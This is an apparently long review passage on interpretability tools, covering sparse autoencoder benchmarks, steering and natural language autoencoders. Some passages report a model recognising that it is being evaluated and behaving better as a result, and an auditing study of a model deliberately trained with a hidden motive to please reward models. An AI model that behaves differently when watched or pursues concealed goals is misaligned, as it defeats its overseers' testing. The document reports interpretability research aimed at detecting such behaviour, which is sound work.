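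### Labelled data and ordinary probes

Someone with labelled examples of a property can train an ordinary probe to detect it instead of using an SAE. Chanin and colleagues compared the two at identifying the first letter of a token, using logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, as the probe. No Gemma Scope SAE had latents that matched the probe. The comparison is unfair as a test of SAEs, because the probe learns from labels that the SAE never sees, but it is still relevant to anyone who has labels and is choosing between the two.

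SAEBench reports similar results. Simple baselines beat SAEs on several of its tasks, which the researchers kept to cover a wide range of abilities. But SAEs clearly outperformed weaker baselines. A single latent classified texts much better than a single dimension of the activation, which was right about 65% of the time, and SAE latents were easier for language models to describe than individual neurons or principal components. Together with the MIB results on causal variables, this suggests that SAEs are better at dividing activations into describable parts than at isolating a variable specified in advance.

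### Choosing latents for steering

Researchers also use SAEs for steering, by adding a latent's decoder direction to the model's activations. Steering with a latent for cake might make a model mention cake when someone asks about its favourite food. AxBench, a benchmark from 2025, uses a language model to rate whether the steered text contains the concept, follows the instruction and is fluent. Each rating is 0, 1 or 2, and the steering score is the harmonic mean of the three. Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give 3 / (1/2 + 1 + 1) = 1.2. A rating of 0 on any of the three makes the steering score 0, as when a model only repeats "cake".

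Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, used AxBench's method to test whether SAEs with more interpretable latents are better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs across five architectures, six levels of sparsity and three language models. They scored interpretability with SAEBench's automated metric and compared the SAEs in pairs. The rank correlation between interpretability and steering performance was 0.298. Ignoring ties, this means the SAE with the higher interpretability score also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The link was strongest in the sparsest SAEs and disappeared in the least sparse ones.

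Latents chosen without regard to how well they steer worked badly for steering, with average scores between 0.13 and 0.17 out of 2. Many latents respond to a concept but have little effect on the output when amplified. An earlier selection rule, the output score, keeps latents that raise the probability of the tokens they seem to represent. Wang, Hu and colleagues proposed amplifying each latent, measuring the change in the model's confidence in its most likely next token, and preferring latents that change it a lot in either direction.

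| Latents used for steering | Gemma-2 (2 billion) | Qwen-2.5 (3 billion) | Gemma-2 (9 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Selecting which latents to use made the same SAEs about twice as good at steering, without any change to their training. Wang, Hu and colleagues report a 52.52% improvement over the output score, but they get that figure by subtracting the output score's average percentage gain over no selection from their own rule's. Measured directly against the output score, the improvement is about 30%. Some of that may come from their procedure, which tried several groups of latents for each SAE and kept the group that steered best. The best average steering score is still only 0.4 out of 2.

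After this selection, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The researchers conclude that interpretability scores cannot be used to choose an SAE for steering. That is right for the scores they tested, but each score describes a whole SAE, while the steering result after selection comes from a few latents. The study therefore does not show whether an individual latent that is easy to interpret is also good for steering.

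### Google DeepMind's change of course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which developed JumpReLU and Gemma Scope, spent much of 2024 on SAEs. By December 2025 it had deprioritised SAEs and concluded that it would have progressed faster by testing them on practical tasks from the start.

The team had hoped that SAEs would turn any activation into a form people could read. Improving the reconstruction trade-off did little to show whether this was possible. The team did learn that SAEs still worked on very large models, and it found designs with lower error. But nobody knew how much error was acceptable, or what an SAE with slightly lower error could do that the previous one couldn't.

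Practical tasks gave clearer answers, many of them disappointing. The team had predicted that a classifier built from a few SAE latents would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but it mostly did not. SAEs also did poorly at removing knowledge from models. A later test involved Claude Sonnet 4.5, which often recognised that it was being evaluated and behaved better as a result. When Anthropic's researchers used steering to reduce this awareness, SAE latents worked no better than ordinary steering vectors. People had wanted SAEs partly to find clean directions for abstract concepts like this one.

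The team still regards SAEs as a powerful way to discover things nobody was looking for. For anyone who already knows what to study, it recommends building a dataset for that topic and using simpler methods. The team considers SAEs useful, but not useful enough to justify the amount of work going into them.

### Discoveries and public tools

The best argument for SAEs is that some findings came from searching their latents without a specific target. For example, researchers found latents that show whether a language model knows facts about the person or thing named in a prompt. They found these without looking at whether the model would refuse to answer, yet steering with them affected how often it said that it didn't know. This is good evidence that the latents reflect something the model uses. Researchers have also used SAEs to uncover a goal that others had deliberately trained into a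 model, and used a related method, cross-layer transcoders, to find signs that a model plans ahead.

Comparisons with probes do not measure this use, because a probe can only find what its labels describe. This use is also harder to score, because a list of successful discoveries does not show how many searches found nothing or whether a method requiring fewer resources would have found the same things.

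Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues defend SAEs on different grounds. Absorption had looked like a fundamental barrier to using SAEs, but a fairly simple change to training removed most of it. They suspect that other problems may be just as easy to fix. The steering results give this some support, since much of the poor steering performance came from how people chose latents.

The work on reconstruction also produced useful tools. Gemma Scope includes SAEs with up to a million latents, and a public website, Neuronpedia, lets anyone look up what activates a particular latent. Gao and colleagues released their code, a set of SAEs for GPT-2 small and a viewer for the GPT-4 SAE. SAEBench's full set of tests takes one to two hours per SAE on a single consumer graphics card, after some initial setup. Chanin and colleagues could look for absorption in hundreds of SAEs because Google DeepMind had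 already trained and published them.

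## An audit of the sparse autoencoder benchmark

SAEBench's scores influence which SAE designs researchers build on, so a misleading score can waste a lot of work. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested the scores themselves. Chanin helped develop SAEBench and led the earlier work on feature absorption. The audit asks five things of a metric:

1. It should rise with an SAE's true quality, wherever researchers know the true quality.
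2. It should rise as an SAE trains.
3. It should give nearly the same score when someone repeats the evaluation on the same SAE with a different random seed.
4. It should differ between SAEs by much more than it fluctuates from one training checkpoint to the next.
5. It should rank SAEs the same way under settings that ought to be interchangeable, such as how many latents the test uses.

No single experiment can check all five, so Chanin ran three tests. One repeats each evaluation on the same SAE, another tracks scores during training, and the third uses artificial data with known features.

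The audit covers sparse probing, automated interpretability, RAVEL, targeted probe perturbation (TPP), spurious correlation removal (SCR) and sae-probes, a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5. It leaves out absorption, which diagnoses one specific fault, and unlearning, which needs chat models.

### The smallest reliable difference

Chanin ran every evaluation five times on one Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents. Because the SAE was the same each time, any spread in the scores was noise. In the results below, the number of latents is how many the probe reads or the test deletes.

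| Metric | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

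As a share of the mean, the noise ranges from about 0.1% for sae-probes with two latents to 39% for TPP with ten.

The last column answers a practical question: if someone evaluates two SAEs once each, how far apart must the scores be before the gap means anything? If one score has standard deviation *s*, the difference between two has standard deviation √2 × *s*. With *s* known exactly, 95% of chance differences would fall within 1.96 times that. Five runs give only a rough estimate of *s*, so the multiplier rises to 2.78:

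smallest reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × *s* ≈ 3.93 × *s*

Suppose one SAE scores 0.094 on TPP with 50 latents and another scores 0.150. The gap of 0.056 is too small to tell the two apart, even though the second score is about 60% higher. The standard deviation is 0.021, so the gap would have to reach a threshold of 0.083.

Averaging several runs per SAE lowers the threshold. Chanin's formula gives about 2.3 × *s* for three runs and 1.5 × *s* for five. (The paper's text gives 1.6 and 1.0 because it leaves out a factor of √2.) With three runs each, the threshold in the example would be about 0.048, and the gap of 0.056 would exceed it.

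This rule accounts only for noise in the evaluation. It can show that one particular SAE scores higher than another, but not that its design is better, because two training runs of the same design also produce different SAEs. The noise varies by up to about a factor of two between the four SAEs Chanin checked, so the thresholds are rules of thumb.

### Scores that fall during training

At the start of training, an SAE's latents are random directions. If a score falls during training, it ranks a barely trained SAE above the finished one, which suggests that it measures something other than quality. But a falling score could in principle be correct, because training rewards reconstruction and sparsity, and absorption shows that these objectives can favour worse latents.

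Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and evaluated them at regular checkpoints. Scores on sparse probing, sae-probes and automated interpretability rose during training, as did RAVEL's combined score. TPP rose with ten or fewer latents deleted, but fell for all four SAEs with 50 or more deleted. SCR fell by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens for the two BatchTopK SAEs, even at its standard setting of ten latents.

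A harder experiment compared SAEs that differ as little as the ones researchers usually compare. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE from three random seeds each. The versions differed only in the number of nested dictionary sizes sampled at each training step. He then divided the variation in every metric into differences between versions, between seeds, and between checkpoints of the same run. In simulations of pure noise, the versions accounted for more than 20% of the variation in fewer than one in a thousand trials.

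Only seven of 34 metrics passed that mark. Four measure reconstruction or the share of latents that are ever active. The other three are sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five, and RAVEL's combined score. For ordinary sparse probing with one latent, the choice of version explained 5% of the variation and the training seed explained 71%, and a different version scored best with each of the three seeds.

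The experiment can't rule out that the four versions are about equally good, in which case a metric shouldn't separate them. Reconstruction error ranked them in the same order for all three seeds, so they do differ in some way, but the last section showed that we can learn little about latents from reconstruction. Either way, if someone had trained each version once and published the one that scored best on sparse probing, the result would mostly have depended on the seed.

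The metrics also ranked these SAEs differently. The average rank correlation between pairs of metrics was 0.44 across the four very different SAEs and 0.08 across the four similar ones. For the similar SAEs, even sparse probing with one latent and sparse probing with ten gave different rankings.

### An artificial model with 16,384 features

A metric can be stable and still measure the wrong thing. Testing for this requires SAEs whose true quality is known, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built artificial activations for the purpose. Their standard model has 16,384 planted features, each a direction in a space of 768 dimensions. To produce an activation, it picks which features are active, gives each a strength, and adds up the directions:

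activation = *c*₁*d*₁ + *c*₂*d*₂ + … + *b*

Here *d* is a feature's direction, *c* is its strength (zero for most features) and *b* is a constant. On average 34 features are active at once, and some are active far more often than others. About two thirds of all the features form trees, in which a feature can be active only when its parent is. For example, "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features, because the same is probably true of SAEs for real language models.

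Since the planted features are known, two scores can measure true quality. One pairs each latent with a different feature and averages how closely their directions match. The other is an F1 score for whether each latent is active exactly when its feature is.

For the audit, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this model, covering five designs at seven levels of sparsity, and added four controls. Two had random weights, one of them with its threshold adjusted to give a normal number of active latents. The third had its decoder directions shuffled, and the fourth was a perfect SAE whose latents were the 4,096 most common planted features. The audit also needed artificial versions of sparse probing, TPP and SCR, with tasks such as detecting whether feature 1,347 is active.

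The table gives the rank correlation between each metric and the direction score across the 35 trained SAEs. A good metric should have a correlation close to 1.

| Metric | Fewest latents | Medium | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1, 4 or 16) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| TPP (10, 100 or 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100 or 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing tracked true quality best, but its scores saturate. With 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE got above 99% accuracy on single features, although their direction scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Sparse probing is therefore more useful for distinguishing poor SAEs from decent ones than decent ones from good ones.

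With ten latents, SCR ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones, although it otherwise looks acceptable at that setting. With 500 latents, better SAEs tended to get worse SCR scores. TPP with ten latents was unrelated to quality on features the SAEs had room to learn, but it had a correlation of 0.42 on rarer features they had no latents for, where a sound metric should show no correlation. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both metrics.

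Another argument against SCR is weaker. SCR's correlation with quality went from 0.90 to −0.10 when Chanin changed how often the planted features occur or how much their strengths vary. But each figure comes from only five trained SAEs, and rank correlations among five items vary a lot by chance.

### What artificial data can establish

Automated interpretability and RAVEL need real language, so neither has been tested this way. In the artificial model, every feature is a straight direction, which may not be true of some concepts in real models. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, how strongly they overlap or how deep their hierarchies go, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had to guess. They also warn that real networks may contain structure nobody has thought to include.

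A good result on this data therefore doesn't show that an SAE will work on a language model. A bad result is more informative, because the data satisfies the assumptions that SAEs rest on. If a design can't recover features here, there is little reason to expect it to do so in a real network. This argument is somewhat weaker for metrics, since a metric could fail because its artificial tasks are a poor copy of the real ones.

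The benchmark has exposed one case of reconstruction improving for the wrong reason. A Matching Pursuit SAE chooses its latents one at a time, each time taking the one that best fits what is still unexplained. It had the best reconstruction of the five designs but scored poorly on both directions and activity. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the features into fewer dimensions, so that they overlapped more, the other designs reconstructed less well. Matching Pursuit reconstructed better, even though its latents matched the planted features less well. It seems to exploit accidental overlaps between features.

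Matryoshka SAEs recovered the planted features best, with an F1 score of up to about 0.88. Ordinary probes reached 0.97.

### Partly random SAEs

Random controls can test the metrics on real language models, where nobody can plant the answer. Chanin applied two of the controls to a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 latents:

| | Sparse probing, 5 latents | Automated interpretability | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
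| Trained SAE | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.697 |
| Decoder shuffled | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.290 |
| Random weights | 0.744 | 0.694 | 0.291 |

The random SAE did worse than the trained one on all six evaluations, though without this control, a score of 0.744 could be mistaken for that of a mediocre SAE. Shuffling the decoder made no difference to the scores on sparse probing, sae-probes or automated interpretability. These three evaluations depend only on the encoder, which determines when a latent is active. They provide no evidence about whether the latent's direction, which people use for steering, is right.

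In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) reached a more pessimistic result with partly random SAEs. They fixed either the encoder or the decoder at random values and trained the rest. In a third version, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) The table shows BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2 with 160 active latents.

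| SAE | Variation explained | Sparse probing, 1 latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

On automated interpretability, the SAE whose decoder stayed near its random starting values scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that, because their baselines match trained SAEs, the usual metrics can't show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

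The claim that the baselines match full training is too strong. The headline comparison takes the best baseline for each metric, and no single baseline does well on every metric. Over two models and several versions of the baselines, full training was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. Where the difference isn't significant, noise may be hiding a real one. The gap between 0.72 and 0.69 on sparse probing is smaller than the 0.035 needed to detect a difference between single runs.

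The baselines can also learn a lot. With a random decoder, the encoder can still train, and sparse probing tests only the encoder. The constraint of 0.8 is looser than it sounds. If *r* is the random start and *f* is a feature perpendicular to it, the direction 0.8*r* + 0.6*f* satisfies the constraint and has a similarity of 0.6 with the feature, whereas two random directions in Gemma-2's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a latent has practically no chance of starting with a similarity of at least 0.8 to any given feature, but this doesn't rule out such partial learning.

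Korznikov and colleagues also tightened the constraint to 0.95, which still allows a similarity of 0.31. The SAEs then scored 0.64 on sparse probing and 0.68 on RAVEL. So SAEs that training has changed much less than usual still get nearly full marks, which is a weakness in the metrics even if those SAEs aren't random. They present their results as a criticism of the evaluations, not of SAEs in general.

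The audit's own artificial data supports the general worry that an SAE can reconstruct its input fairly well while missing most of the underlying features. The data contained 3,200 planted features that occurred at very different rates. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained 71% of the variation but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common ones. TopK recovered 43%.

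### SAEs trained on random networks

Another control randomises the language model instead of the SAE. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. In many settings, the SAEs got similar reconstruction and automated interpretability scores on both. The scores did fall to near chance when the researchers replaced the input with fresh noise at every token, so not every SAE scores well.

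The likely explanation is that a random network still passes on information about which word it received, so an SAE can find latents for single words, which are easy to describe. In an untrained copy of the largest model, one latent responded to "trainers" and another to "papers". In the trained model, by contrast, one responded to "Development" and "Authority" in phrases about economic development.

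Heap and colleagues measured this difference by how widely a latent's activity spreads over distinct tokens. The spread grew in later layers of trained models but stayed low in random ones. They claim only that a high average score for automated interpretability doesn't show that SAEs learn something from trained models, not that SAEs learn nothing from them. Sparse probing and SCR are better at distinguishing trained networks from random ones, as SAEBench's own test on a random network showed.

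### Features that recur across seeds

If SAEs find the features a model uses, two SAEs trained on the same data should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs once by encoder and once by decoder, and counted a pair as shared if it appeared in both pairings with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

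SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30% of their latents, and SAEs with 32,000 latents on a small Pythia model shared 42%. Training more SAEs reduced the proportion of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of one SAE's latents still had no counterpart in any other. Many of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret, so a single SAE misses features that another run would have found.

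SAEs with the 2023 design's ReLU and sparsity penalty were more consistent than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 had found that more than 90% of latents recurred. TopK SAEs had better reconstruction, and comparing designs only by error and sparsity would not have shown that they were less consistent. Larger dictionaries also reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it.

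Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is one useful way to divide up activations, not a list of the model's true features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) make the result look less damaging. They found that the latents that recur carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while the unstable ones matter little individually and mostly respond to rare, superficial patterns in the text.

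Unstable latents also aren't pure noise, because several of them together can cover the same small region of activation space in every run, even if they divide it differently each time. A claim about the region may then hold up when someone retrains the SAE, even if a claim about one latent doesn't.

### Published rankings with small margins

The audit leaves large differences between SAE designs mostly intact. Matryoshka's roughly tenfold advantage on absorption is far too big to be noise of the kind Chanin measured, though the audit didn't cover that metric. Matryoshka also came first on SCR and TPP, two of the five SAEBench metrics it led, but those results are now weak evidence. Its results on artificial data partly make up for this, since it recovered planted features best there too. That data contains the hierarchies Matryoshka was designed for, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that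 its lead persisted when they varied the hierarchies' depth.

A new sparsity penalty or training trick that gains only a hundredth or two on sparse probing, from one training run and one evaluation, hasn't been shown to help. Most rankings of BatchTopK against JumpReLU haven't been established either, and the two also came out nearly equal on the artificial data. Hill-climbing depends on small steps like these. If the benchmark can't detect them, researchers will keep some changes that do nothing and discard some that work.

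Repeating an evaluation takes fairly little time and money. Chanin's study of reseed noise, with four SAEs and five runs of each evaluation, took about 40 hours on one data-centre GPU and $30 of model calls. Training each design from several seeds takes longer, at about three hours per run for the small Matryoshka SAEs and twelve for the larger comparison.

The one relevant change to SAEBench since its original publication is the addition of sae-probes, which uses more datasets and trains probes more carefully. This cut the standard deviation with one latent from 0.009 to 0.001. TPP and SCR were still part of the suite when Chanin audited it.

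## Explanations in words: scoring them and training on the score

SAEs have too many latents for people to describe by hand, so researchers have language models write the descriptions and score each one by how well it predicts the latent's activity. In 2026 researchers also began training language models to describe whole activations, using a score that does not measure whether the description is true.

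### Scoring a label

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced the standard procedure in OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*:

1. Show a language model some texts that strongly activate a unit, with the unit's value at each token, and ask for a short label.
2. Give a second language model only the label, and ask it to predict the unit's value at each token of some test texts.
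3. Compare the predictions with the real values. The closer the match, the higher the score.

In a cheaper version, the second model predicts only whether each text activates the unit. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that develops such methods, estimates that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 latents costs about $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

The score depends heavily on the test texts. Suppose a latent responds to citrus fruit, and two candidate labels are "citrus fruit" and "food". The test has ten texts that activate the latent and ten random texts that don't. The random texts are about tax law, football and so on, but one mentions bread. Predictions from "citrus fruit" are correct for all 20 texts and predictions from "food" for 19, so the vague label scores 95%. If we replace the random texts with ten about apples, rice and other non-citrus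 foods, "citrus fruit" still scores 100%, but "food" drops to 50%, which is no better than guessing.

Testing the label "food" on ordinary text would also show that it is too vague. If the latent is active on 1 token in 1,000 and 20 in 1,000 are about food, the label is correct for only 5% of the tokens where it predicts activity.

### Raising the label scores

Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, each a single dimension inside an MLP. Most labels scored poorly, though more than 1,000 scored at least 0.8 out of 1. People wrote better labels than GPT-4. Scores rose when a more capable model wrote the labels, and when GPT-4 thought of possible counterexamples and revised each label after seeing how the neuron responded to them.

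Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to label every neuron in a Llama-3.1 model of the same size. Its labels scored about as well as a human expert's on automated metrics. *NeuronScope* (2026) hill-climbs on individual labels, revising each one repeatedly to make it more precise. It also gives several labels to a neuron that responds to several unrelated things, because a single label that covers them all tends to be vague.

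High scores did not guarantee good labels. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) examined GPT-4's labels for the 0.6% of neurons that GPT-4 itself rated as well explained. When a label implied that a neuron should be active, the neuron was active only 64% of the time. The researchers also intervened on the neurons and found little or no effect on how the model handled the concepts in the labels. OpenAI had warned that a label might describe only a correlation and fail on unfamiliar texts. Labels for networks with random weights can also score well, as the previous section described.

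### Natural language autoencoders

A label describes how a unit behaves across many texts. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a single activation, meaning the model's state at one token of one text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed the method at Anthropic. Like an SAE, an NLA compresses an activation and then tries to rebuild it, but the compressed version is a passage of English:

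1. Take the activation *h* from one layer of the model under study, at one token, and scale it to length 1.
2. The verbaliser, a modified copy of the model, receives *h* in place of one word in a fixed prompt. It writes a few short paragraphs about *h* without seeing the original text.
3. The reconstructor, a copy of the model's earlier layers, reads only those paragraphs and outputs an estimate *ĥ*.
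4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the squared error ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², and gives the verbaliser a higher reward the smaller this error is.

Reinforcement learning trains the verbaliser by making highly rewarded outputs more likely. In the NLAs for open models, the verbaliser writes several explanations of the same activation, and training favours the ones that led to better reconstructions than the others.

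*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that a model could learn to explain its own features better than other models could, including more capable ones. This is some reason to use copies of a model to explain it.

Researchers measure progress by the share of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − (average ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Here *h̄* is the average activation. If always guessing *h̄* gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA gives an error of 0.15, the NLA explains 70% of the variance.

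This objective doesn't reward explanations for being readable or true. If the verbaliser wrote "banana" for every activation from a legal contract, the reconstructor could learn what "banana" stood for, and the reward would be as high as if the verbaliser had written "legal contract".

Two additions keep the text readable. The first is a warm start, in which Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and guesses what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each one. The researchers fine-tune the verbaliser to write these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the guesses. After the warm start, the reconstructions explain 30% to 40% of the variance, and reinforcement learning raises this to between 60% and 80%. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs degenerated into garbled text even as reconstruction improved. The second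 addition is a penalty for drifting too far from the way the verbaliser wrote after the warm start.

### Evidence that the explanations became more informative

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and tested them on five tasks where the researchers could tell in advance what an activation should contain, such as a user's occupation implied by the conversation. Scores improved during training for all three models, though sometimes only slightly. For example, the Opus 4.6 NLA's score on a classification task rose from 83% to 86%.

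The researchers acknowledge that a language model could probably do well on these tasks just by reading the original text. *Do Natural Language Interpretability Methods Convey Privileged Information?* found the same problem with datasets from earlier work, where methods for verbalising activations could succeed without access to the model's internals.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, designed a harder test in which the language model Qwen3-8B had to guess when a piece of prose was written, or its author's age group or native language. For almost all of the 32 wordings of the question, Qwen3-8B guessed better from an NLA's explanations of its activations than from the text itself. The explanations therefore added information that the model could not report when asked directly. Mossing also worked on the original NLA study, so the test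 is not fully independent.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points or translating them into French. Each change reduced the variance explained only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the text.

They also edited explanations to test whether this would change the model's behaviour. Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the explanation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse and edited related words to match, then reconstructed an activation from each version of the explanation. When they steered the model with the difference between the two activations, the couplet ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

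The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the steering may simply have made that word more likely. In another experiment, a user asked for an odd number while the system prompt promised a reward for even ones, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steering with the difference made odd answers much more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanation captured one of the model's beliefs. But the steering might instead act like an added instruction, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out, so the experiment shows that the state influences the answer, but not that it is a belief.

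The same dispute applies to evaluation awareness, when a model recognises that it is being tested. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), NLA explanations pointed to such awareness on 26% of problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The measure also rose and fell as expected when the researchers steered the model towards or away from evaluation awareness, and tended to fall when they made test prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that an internal state that tracked only how artificial a prompt looks would have behaved the same way.

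The most practical result came from debugging. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The explanations mentioned the other language long before the model used it, so the researchers suspected faulty training data. They found training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not.

Karvonen and colleagues doubt that people needed an NLA to think of this cause. They described the behaviour and three others from the NLA study to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, whose training data predates the study, and asked for five possible causes of each. For each behaviour, both models named the published cause among their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The NLA may still have helped people decide which guess to pursue.

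### Finding a planted motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs in an auditing game. The target was a version of Haiku 3.5 from an earlier study involving several of the same researchers. It had been trained to do whatever it believed reward models (the systems that score answers during training) would rate highly. It had learned their supposed preferences from documents about a fictional Oxford study. This produced odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes. An AI agent investigated the model and won if it found the common cause of these habits.

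| Tools, without access to the training data | Share of investigations won |
|---|---|
| With an NLA | 12% to 15% |
| Without an NLA, including with other interpretability tools | Under 3% |

The researchers had trained both the NLA and the SAE on generic text. The SAE had latents for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but did not help the agent find the underlying motive. The NLA's explanations sometimes connected a habit to known biases of reward models, or named the Oxford study, but they did not help the agent find significantly more habits. An agent that could search the documents used to plant the motive did well without an NLA, and adding one did not help.

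The NLA had two advantages that an auditor might lack. The researchers trained it at a layer where earlier work had already found a feature for reward-model bias, and NLAs from a later layer did not mention reward models. The verbaliser also started as a copy of the target, so it had already learned about the Oxford study. When it named the study, it may have been recalling what it had already learned instead of reading the activation. This may not matter much for auditing, since a correct lead is useful wherever it comes from, but it matters more if we want to know what a particular activation contains.

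NLAs may also be reusable. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found that an NLA still works on lightly fine-tuned versions of its original model. Reconstruction quality dropped noticeably only for the largest of the four models they tested.

### False explanations that reconstruct well

NLA explanations contain many false statements. For text about Korean historical records, the Opus 4.6 NLA named a specific source that the text never mentioned. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an independent study from a 2026 research training programme, measured that NLA's accuracy at 64% for claims about themes, 28% for names and 24% for details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the explanations of neighbouring tokens, and they recommend reading explanations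 for their themes. They can check only claims about the text this way, not claims about the model's reasoning.

The independent study, *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, also directly tested whether good reconstruction requires true explanations. The researchers trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, one with the usual warm start and one for which they told Claude to make every statement about the text false. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the claims in each NLA's explanations.

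| | Usual warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the warm start | 61% | 33% |
| Variance explained after reinforcement learning | 70% | 68% |
| Accuracy of claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Accuracy of claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Reinforcement learning almost closed the gap in reconstruction but left the second NLA's explanations almost entirely false. It also made the first NLA less accurate. In the Claude NLAs, by contrast, the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

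One likely explanation is that most of the score comes from the last paragraph, which usually quotes the final token. Claude tended to quote that token correctly even when it made everything else up. An NLA trained to write only this paragraph explained 67% of the variance. False statements may also carry information if they are false in a consistent way, as in the "banana" example.

Reinforcement learning did remove text that didn't help reconstruction. When the researchers added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every warm-start explanation, it disappeared within 100 training steps. The objective therefore penalises padding but not false statements. The study used a small model and a fifth of the documents Anthropic usually uses for that model, so larger NLAs might behave differently. Their explanations are certainly more accurate, even though the Opus 4.6 NLA explains less of the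 variance (61%) than this small one.

Šekrst and Geld frame the general problem as the difference between identifying an activation and describing it. A library shelf mark identifies a book exactly but reveals almost nothing about the plot. Reconstruction tests only whether an explanation identifies the activation.

### Longer training and a reward for truth

Bazzani and Mossing followed several abilities through 500 steps of reinforcement learning, averaging over 12 runs with Qwen3-8B. Everything they tracked improved greatly in the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving but the abilities diverged:

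| Ability | After the first 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Revealing a secret word that the model was trained to hide | Kept improving for most of training |
| Naming a concept that researchers had added by steering | Kept improving for most of training |
| Showing whether a misleading hint caused a wrong answer | No further improvement |
| Revealing a writer's age group | No further improvement |
| Naming the method behind a mathematical answer | Declined |
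| Revealing when a text was written | Declined |

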